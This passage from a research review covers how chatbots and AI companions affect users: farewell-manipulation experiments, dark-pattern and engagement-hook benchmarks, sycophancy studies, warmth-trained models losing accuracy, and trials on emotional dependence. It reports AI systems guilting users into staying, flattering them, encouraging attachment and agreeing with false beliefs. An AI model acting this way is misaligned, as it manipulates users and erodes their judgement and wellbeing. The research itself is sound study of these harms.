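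A second experiment with 1,160 people tested this more directly, using a message that appealed to fear of missing out. The message raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. A month of nightly conversations might still change the effect, particularly for appeals to guilt.

Politeness also seems to have mattered. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants answered one of the five tactics. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of these conversations and were polite about leaving in 43%. One person whom Jessie had tried to restrain suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Another replied less politely, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

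Two features of the first experiment make it hard to tell how much of the effect came from manipulation. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye when their paid session ended, so the participants hadn't themselves decided to leave. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the other five invited an answer. A harmless question such as "Did you want that recipe before you go?" might also have kept people for another minute. Comparing the five replies with such a question would separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

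### Whether the tactics pay

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated how they would react. Of the five tactics, only trying to restrain the user, implying hurt and pressing for an answer clearly increased people's wish to quit the app. These three tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about it. Appealing to fear of missing out, which had kept people talking longest, increased neither the wish to quit nor the inclination to warn others.

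De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. In the experiment, however, participants rated the message as more manipulative than the neutral one, but didn't hold it against the app. A later summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. If so, the tactic may become less effective when a companion says it has "one more thing" to tell the user every night.

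The cruder tactics make least business sense for a subscription app, which earns nothing from an extra minute of use and loses money if subscribers leave. In a hypothetical example, if clingy farewells raised monthly churn from 10% to 12%, the average stay would fall from ten months to 8.3, and the company would lose a sixth of its subscription revenue from each customer. What people say after reading about a fictional app is a poor guide to whether they would cancel a companion app they have used for a year. Companies could measure the real effect with an A/B test that tracked cancellations for several months. A one-week test that counted messages would probably make the clingy version look better.

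### When persuasion becomes manipulation

People often try to delay each other's departure without doing anything wrong, and a host who says "Leaving already?" is usually being kind. De Freitas and colleagues count a farewell reply as manipulative if it invokes a particular emotion, follows a clear signal that the user is leaving, and tries to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. It isn't always possible to tell from a transcript whether a reply exploited emotional vulnerability, even though the user's goodbye is on record.

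One reasonable test of whether a reply to a goodbye is manipulative is whether it would still persuade a user who knew what was behind it. Suppose a user tells a companion that they have been drinking and are about to take a sleeping pill, then says goodnight. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would be a good reply if a warning followed. If the companion has nothing to tell them, or invents a selfie, the reply is manipulative because it works only while the user doesn't know that.

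"I exist solely for you" is harder to judge. Most users presumably know that a companion won't suffer when they log off, yet some of Jessie's users comforted it anyway. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that very few people mistake a chatbot for a human, but that knowing it isn't one doesn't stop them from responding socially. A reply can therefore exploit users' good manners without deceiving them. In such cases, deception matters less than whether the user has said they want to leave and the reply makes leaving feel rude without giving them a reason to stay.

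Role-play complicates this, because some adults want a possessive character. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design code that lets an informed adult override its defaults, for instance by asking for role-play. But someone who agrees to a scene hasn't agreed to stay in it indefinitely. When it is unclear whether "I'm going to head off now" is part of the story, the companion could ask or say goodnight.

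Whether users enjoy a tactic is a less reliable test of manipulation than it may seem. De Freitas and colleagues treat a lack of enjoyment as a sign that the tactics are manipulative, but users wouldn't enjoy the sleeping-pill warning either, and they often enjoy flattery.

### Scoring models for retention-seeking behaviour

Researchers have tried to measure such behaviour with benchmarks that give many models the same prompts. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now old, on 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, and used other language models to judge the replies. In the "user retention" category, the judges looked for attempts to build a sense of friendship, especially ones that misrepresented what a chatbot is, rather than attempts to stop users leaving. The models showed this pattern 77% of the time on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5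 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

HumaneBench, a test of 15 models in 800 scenarios, measures how well they respect users' attention, according to Built In. ForkLog reports that models encouraged people to keep chatting even after hours of conversation, without being instructed to.

Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including four from September 2026, on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. They checked the replies against nine rules, one of which forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that extend a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, had broken them in 67.3%. The researchers selected messages that had led older models to break the rules, so these aren't rates for ordinary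 use. Most of the rules concern behaviour other than engagement hooks, such as flattery or claiming human experiences.

Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate of engagement hooks, but this rule is among the hardest to score. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, flagged hooks in 49% of the replies it checked, while GPT-5.4 flagged them in 79% of the same replies. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 19 of 20 examples, so the disagreement may come more from the automated judges than from the concept of a hook. When the researchers slightly reworded users' messages, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. The overall ranking of models was much steadier, with Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra in the first two places under all three judges.

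Singh and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a user's attachment over the course of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 played four kinds of user, who in most tests grew steadily more attached to the chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. Judges scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. Grok 4.1 Fast told one simulated user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." A second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but the highest average was 2.4 times the lowest rather than seven times.

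Singh and colleagues tested earlier versions of Grok than Huang and colleagues did, so its poor results here are consistent with its good results in Huang and colleagues' test. Claude's position differs partly because the tests measure different things. A model can refuse to play the part of a partner and still flatter people or end its replies with unnecessary offers.

Huang and colleagues sent their messages without a system prompt, and Kran and colleagues note that they couldn't test the private prompts used in commercial chatbots. So a model could score well in these tests and still produce teasers once a company adds its own instructions, notifications and characters. Researchers can detect this by auditing finished apps, as De Freitas and colleagues did, but they have to repeat the audit whenever a company changes its product.

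## How agreeable chatbots affect users' checking and judgement

A chatbot's agreeableness may affect how carefully people check what it tells them. Researchers often measure this vigilance by giving people a chatbot that makes mistakes and recording what they do. They can count how often people catch errors, check answers elsewhere, follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. They need the last count because someone who rejected every answer would never be misled, but would also get nothing from the chatbot.

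### How often people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

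| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| People who consulted it followed its advice | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| People who consulted it rejected its advice | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| People solved the puzzle, whether or not they consulted it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

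Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were tempting ones that some participants would have given on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

People who supervise machines that rarely fail can develop a similar habit, called complacency. The longer a machine runs without failing, the less reason they have to look closely, so they may miss a failure when it comes. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so their experiment doesn't show how people would treat one that was nearly always right. But the participants may have brought habits they had learned from more accurate chatbots.

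### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved well, which is harder to check than the answers to the puzzles. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than the human advisers did.

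On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models endorsed it "48%" more. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the researchers also treat the models' 51% endorsement rate in another test as a difference from a human rate of zero. The models' rate on the advice requests would then be about 87%. The other test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community had decided that all of these posters were. In a third test, the models endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

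For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the rates cover only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. The median model did so in 885 of its replies to the 3,027 advice requests, fewer than a third. The forum result is also weaker than it looks, because every poster in the sample had been in the wrong and a model answering at random would have sided with half of them. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence that models favour the user.

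Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people's ratings when the reply or chatbot agreed with them differed from ratings when it disagreed.

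| | First hypothetical experiment | Second hypothetical experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Repairing the conflict included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a reply that agreed with them, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose reply disagreed.

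People nevertheless preferred the agreeing chatbot. They rated its replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted it 6–9% more. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. This is some evidence that flattery brings people back, although it measures intention rather than actual return visits.

Replies labelled as coming from an AI influenced people's judgement just as much as identical replies attributed to a person, even though people rated them lower. A warm, chatty tone didn't change the replies' influence either, as long as the content stayed the same.

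The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that decided without advice. In the live chat, the instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. Nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chat, and a participant whose friend had treated them badly may have been right not to apologise.

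### Whether people see through flattery

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with a game in which 557 people tried to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. After each set, participants told a chatbot their guess at the rule and how sure they were, and it gave them another set.

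Suppose you think two rules are equally likely, "even numbers" and the narrower "even numbers that go up by two". Suppose also that one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. If a random example goes up by two, the narrow rule becomes ten times as likely as the broad one, and a second such example makes it 100 times as likely. But a chatbot that offers 8-10-12 because you have just suggested the narrow rule would have offered it whichever rule was true, so the odds shouldn't change. A perfectly logical person who didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples would grow more confident in the narrow rule even if it was wrong.

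When the chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with GPT-5.1 when it had no instructions about which sets to choose, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with chatbots instructed to agree. When Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule, slightly more than with the default chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than praise.

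The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without advice, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

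The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without advice. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that AI advice would push the two sides apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than no advice did. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

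Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount a chatbot's flattery and still use the information it gives them, much as employers discount the praise in a reference letter. If so, flattery would mislead people mainly when it exceeded what they were used to. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. Similarly, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who suspected flattery were much less likely to spiral into a false belief, though some still did.

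The two experiments with real people are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot still mentioned some arguments against the user's leaning, while a chatbot in the number game that offered only confirming examples gave people no evidence to correct their mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann also included a group that received no advice, which Cheng and colleagues did not. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks did not involve participants' own quarrels, where people may be keener to hear that they were right.

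The studies also seem to differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' participants were comparing support with condemnation. People may like about as much agreement as current chatbots provide, in which case ratings would discourage companies from making chatbots much blunter or much more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

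### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a chatbot friendlier can unintentionally make it more likely to agree with mistakes. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts, and trained five models on the rewritten replies.

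The warm models had higher error rates than the originals, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is less than the paper's headline range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

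Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. With one exception among the smallest models, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could release a less accurate chatbot without noticing.

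One possible explanation is that people often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort, and models learn to comfort and to avoid contradiction together from human writing. But the two don't inevitably go together. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They also note that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that users may seldom mix sadness with factual questions.

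No users took part in this study, so it doesn't show whether people would believe the extra mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone alone made no difference to people's judgement. Warmth may therefore be dangerous mainly because it changes what the chatbot tells people, rather than because it makes them less likely to question it.

### Relying on AI at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI in office work and other knowledge-based jobs. They collected 936 examples of tasks and asked when people had thought critically and how much effort it took. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from finding information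 to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. Some lacked time to check the AI's answers, and others didn't know enough about a subject to improve them.

A survey like this can't show whether people missed more errors, because someone who misses an error can't report it. It also doesn't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less, since they may trust AI most with routine tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe their own thoughts. They also point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have considered it carefully first. Shaw and Nave's findings are another reason to be cautious about self-reports, since access to a chatbot that was often wrong made their participants more confident.

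Experiments provide more direct evidence. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a finding that knowledge workers with AI assistance were more likely to get a task wrong when it was beyond the system's abilities. Long-term reliance may also weaken the skills people need to notice such failures. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's much older argument that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need when something unusual happens. Shaw and Nave cite evidence that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it.

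### Designs that make people check

One way to keep users careful is to have them answer before they see the AI's answer. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's and has a reason to look again if the two disagree. A delay before the AI's answer appears also gives people time to form a view, although they can spend that time on something else.

A chatbot can also show its uncertainty, for instance by marking the claims with the lowest confidence ratings. This helps people focus on checking the claims that most need it, but only if the ratings are accurate. If claims rated 90% certain are right only 60% of the time, the ratings will make people too confident in them.

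Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs that they call cognitive forcing functions. According to Lee and colleagues, making people wait for the AI's output or interact with it reduced over-reliance significantly more than explaining the output did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Later work points in a similar direction. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that explanations alone don't solve the problem. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) cites evidence that short critiques shown alongside an AI's output can make people examine it more closely. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred more automated help because it was easier, although it supported their thinking less.

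In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20-cent bonuses and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The bonuses and feedback raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People can be more careful when they have a reason to be, but even the participants given bonuses and feedback accepted most of the faulty advice. Outside a laboratory, few users get immediate feedback on whether a chatbot was right.

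Companies that choose designs by users' ratings would tend to drop the ones that make people check. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. Users catch ten of the mistakes with the ordinary design and 30 with one that makes them answer first. The second design helps them catch 20 more mistakes but adds work to all 1,000 questions. Everyone notices the extra work, but people who would otherwise have missed a mistake don't know that the design helped them. Users who catch more mistakes may even give the chatbot more thumbs-down ratings, so the safer design could look less accurate in an A/B test. A company could avoid this by planting known errors in a test and counting how many users catch, as Shaw and Nave did.

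### When checking isn't worth the effort

Checking takes time, and relying on an accurate system can be rational, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and a five-minute check catches three-quarters of its errors. Checking 100 answers would take more than eight hours and catch 1.5 errors on average, or about one every five and a half hours. That would be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film recommendations. If the chatbot were wrong 20% of the time, it would take only about 33 minutes of checking to catch each error.

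Shaw and Nave's results can even support relying on the chatbot. It was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for those without it. If people followed its advice at the same rates regardless of its accuracy, access would help them whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, while someone who always consulted it and followed its advice would solve 95%. People would then get far more puzzles wrong by rejecting or ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

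Users have difficulty judging how accurate a chatbot is on a particular subject. They will often find out quickly if a spreadsheet formula it wrote is wrong, but they may never find out if its advice not to apologise to a friend was wrong, because the friend may just stop calling.

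## Evidence on emotional dependence among adults

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for this, and few used companion apps.

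Some adults grow attached to the chatbots they use. Randomised trials show that a chatbot's design can increase attachment. The evidence that attachment harms most adults is weaker, and much of it comes from comparing heavy users with light users, who may have differed from the start.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers use questionnaires to measure both emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence is a strong felt need for a chatbot, with distress when it is unavailable, and problematic use is use that people struggle to control. A person can have one without the other. For example, a widower might dread losing a chatbot he talks to for ten minutes a day, and an office worker might neglect her job to use a chatbot she feels no attachment to.

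*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence with the Affective Dependence Scale and problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. On both, people rate their agreement with a list of statements from 1 to 5, and their score is the average. One statement about dependence, in a version adapted for AI, is "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available". According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), the problematic use scale covers preoccupation with ChatGPT, lost sleep, neglected tasks, hiding one's use from others and turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety.

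People with the same average score can have given quite different answers. On a nine-statement scale, someone who answers 4 to three statements and 1 to the other six averages 2, the same as someone who mildly disagrees with all nine.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition. The problematic use scale takes its structure from the criteria for behavioural addictions. DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, lists nine signs of internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, defines gaming disorder by impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing to play despite harm.

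Critics cited by Suh and colleagues argue against treating intensive ChatGPT use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and damage to a person's life. A programmer who consults a chatbot all day may show none of these. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, reply that overlooking real problems also harms people.

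To find such problems, Shen and colleagues searched Reddit forums and analysed 334 posts and comments whose writers described their own addictive use. They identified three types:

- **Escapist Roleplay** (125 entries): people become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, sometimes preferring them to their own lives.
- **Pseudosocial Companion** (86 entries): people treat the chatbot as a partner, close friend or therapist.
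- **Epistemic Rabbit Hole** (13 entries): people can't stop pursuing questions and information.

The other 110 entries had no clear type. Shen and colleagues think all three types depend on what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort. Different features seem to matter for each type. Role-players often mentioned being able to customise characters and scenes, while people attached to a companion mentioned its constant agreement. The remedies may differ too. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity may help role-players more than other users.

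Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55% mentioned preoccupation, 32% interference with other activities, 23% failed attempts to cut down and 19% distress when not using the chatbot. These accounts are good evidence that some people have the problems critics require before calling something an addiction. They can't show how common such problems are, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". No one examined the writers clinically.

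Questionnaire results can also differ from people's own judgement. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots mostly disagreed with the statements on the established dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the strongest disagreement. They were more inclined to agree that they became "fully absorbed" when using a chatbot.

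When these young adults called themselves dependent, they usually meant that they turned to a chatbot first, used it for nearly everything and let it make decisions for them. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship. Those who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length didn't clearly differ between the two groups.

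Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales may miss an important kind of dependence. People may also call themselves dependent in a loose sense, as they might say they depend on their car. Among those who described themselves as dependent, the median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, so many seem to have thought that they relied on chatbots, but not too much. Others described their skills getting weaker or feeling unable to decide anything alone, which would be a problem even if they felt no affection for the chatbot.

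### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to classify more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. The software looked for signs such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and on its heaviest users. They defined heavy users as the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a particular day.

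Emotional conversations with ChatGPT were rare even among heavy users. Of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, the majority showed most signs of emotional engagement in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months of the study, most people's behaviour changed little, but a small group had emotional conversations steadily more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

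In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026 would be 1.8 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment and would miss people who felt attached but didn't reveal it in that week's messages. It also doesn't measure harm, since some attached users may be content.

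### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The same group also ran a four-week trial, which OpenAI says was meant to identify how features such as the model's personality affect users. The researchers gave people a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their own choice. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished the trial.

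*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Phang and colleagues found that the 10% of participants who spent the most time with the chatbot socialised less by the end and reported more dependence and problematic use.

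Phang and colleagues' account of the trial is more favourable to voice. They report that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because a voice may itself change how long people talk. If an engaging voice led mildly lonely people to talk for an hour a day, while only very lonely people typed for that long, comparing the two groups at an hour a day would make voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect. Fang and colleagues' finding of no significant effect is therefore safer to rely on.

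On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the same might have happened without ChatGPT. Design may still matter even though the trial found no difference between versions, because most people used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day, and the "engaging" voice was only ChatGPT with different instructions.

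### Five levels of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, changed the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They targeted relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes simulated emotion, claims to have had experiences, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user.

Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector", a list of numbers that can be added to those Meta's Llama-3.1-70B computes as it processes text. Adding the vector made replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers created five versions of the model by adding the full vector, adding half of it, leaving the model unchanged, subtracting half and subtracting the full vector. Written instructions could have produced a similar range, but users can talk a chatbot out of them. In tests, the steered model kept its manner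 even when someone asked it to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool.

Participants talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person would discuss emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the study.

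The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
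| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from rising ratings for the relationship-avoiding versions, and the rest from falling ratings for the relationship-seeking ones. A company that tested both for a single day would therefore overestimate how much people would prefer the relationship-seeking version a month later.

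Sadness at parting, which the researchers call separation distress, instead rose by about two points a week on average across all versions, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. Over the same period, people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people may keep wanting something they like less and less.

Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been ordinary sadness that something enjoyable was ending. But this can't explain why distress was higher with the friendlier versions, since everyone's conversations ended on the same schedule.

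Attachment was strongest with half the vector added. With all of it added, the chatbot's displays of feeling seem to have put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama with 0.28 of the vector added, which is closer to the half that produced the most attachment than to the full vector. Companies could reach that level by training on users' approval, without intending to make people attached.

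At the end of the trial, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. They received no extra pay for staying, yet 44% said goodbye. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate trial, in which 1,506 people used the chatbot for only one session. But the friendlier versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than the colder ones, so this test only partly supports the questionnaire results.

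### No gain in wellbeing

People who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month showed no measurable difference in emotional or social health from those who used a colder one. The measure of emotional health combined questions on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and its margin of error excluded effects larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly more just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

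People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Talking about their feelings may not have harmed them, though. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed emotions were about the same. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one session or a month of use.

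Memory had little effect on most outcomes. People still found friendly versions without memory more personal than cold ones, so warmth may give users some of the sense of being known that companies try to create with memory.

The trial can't completely separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that turning the vector up also made the model much more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have come from the model agreeing with participants. The participants were also paid volunteers who typed to a fairly old model for a few minutes a day. People who choose an AI companion, name it and talk to it for hours could react more strongly.

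### What a "number needed to harm" of 23 means

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant changed over the month. Some 23% showed a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency, in which people liked the chatbot less but felt sadder about stopping. To express how much design affected this, they used a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one more person to be harmed than would have been otherwise:

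number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the treatment − risk without it)

Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.28 for developing the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one. As an illustration, rates of 24.8% and 20.5% would fit that ratio. The difference would be 43 extra cases per 1,000 people with a relationship-seeking chatbot, or about one for every 23.

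There was about one extra case for every 11 people, or nine per 100, with a relationship-seeking chatbot that discussed emotional matters, compared with a relationship-avoiding one that discussed politics. This is probably the more relevant comparison for AI companions.

The figure of one in 23 refers to additional cases among users of a friendly chatbot compared with a cold one, which also had many cases, so it is not the share of friendly-chatbot users who become dependent. "Harm" is also a strong word for the pattern, since nobody diagnosed the participants with anything and the main analysis went by the direction of change. A slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough to count, and sadness rose for most people as the trial ended.

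The statistical evidence for the figure of 23 is also modest. Kirk and colleagues tested only whether friendliness increased the pattern, and got a p-value of 0.025. A test that also allowed for a decrease would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the combined figure of 11 is considerably stronger.

### Trials that found no harm or some relief

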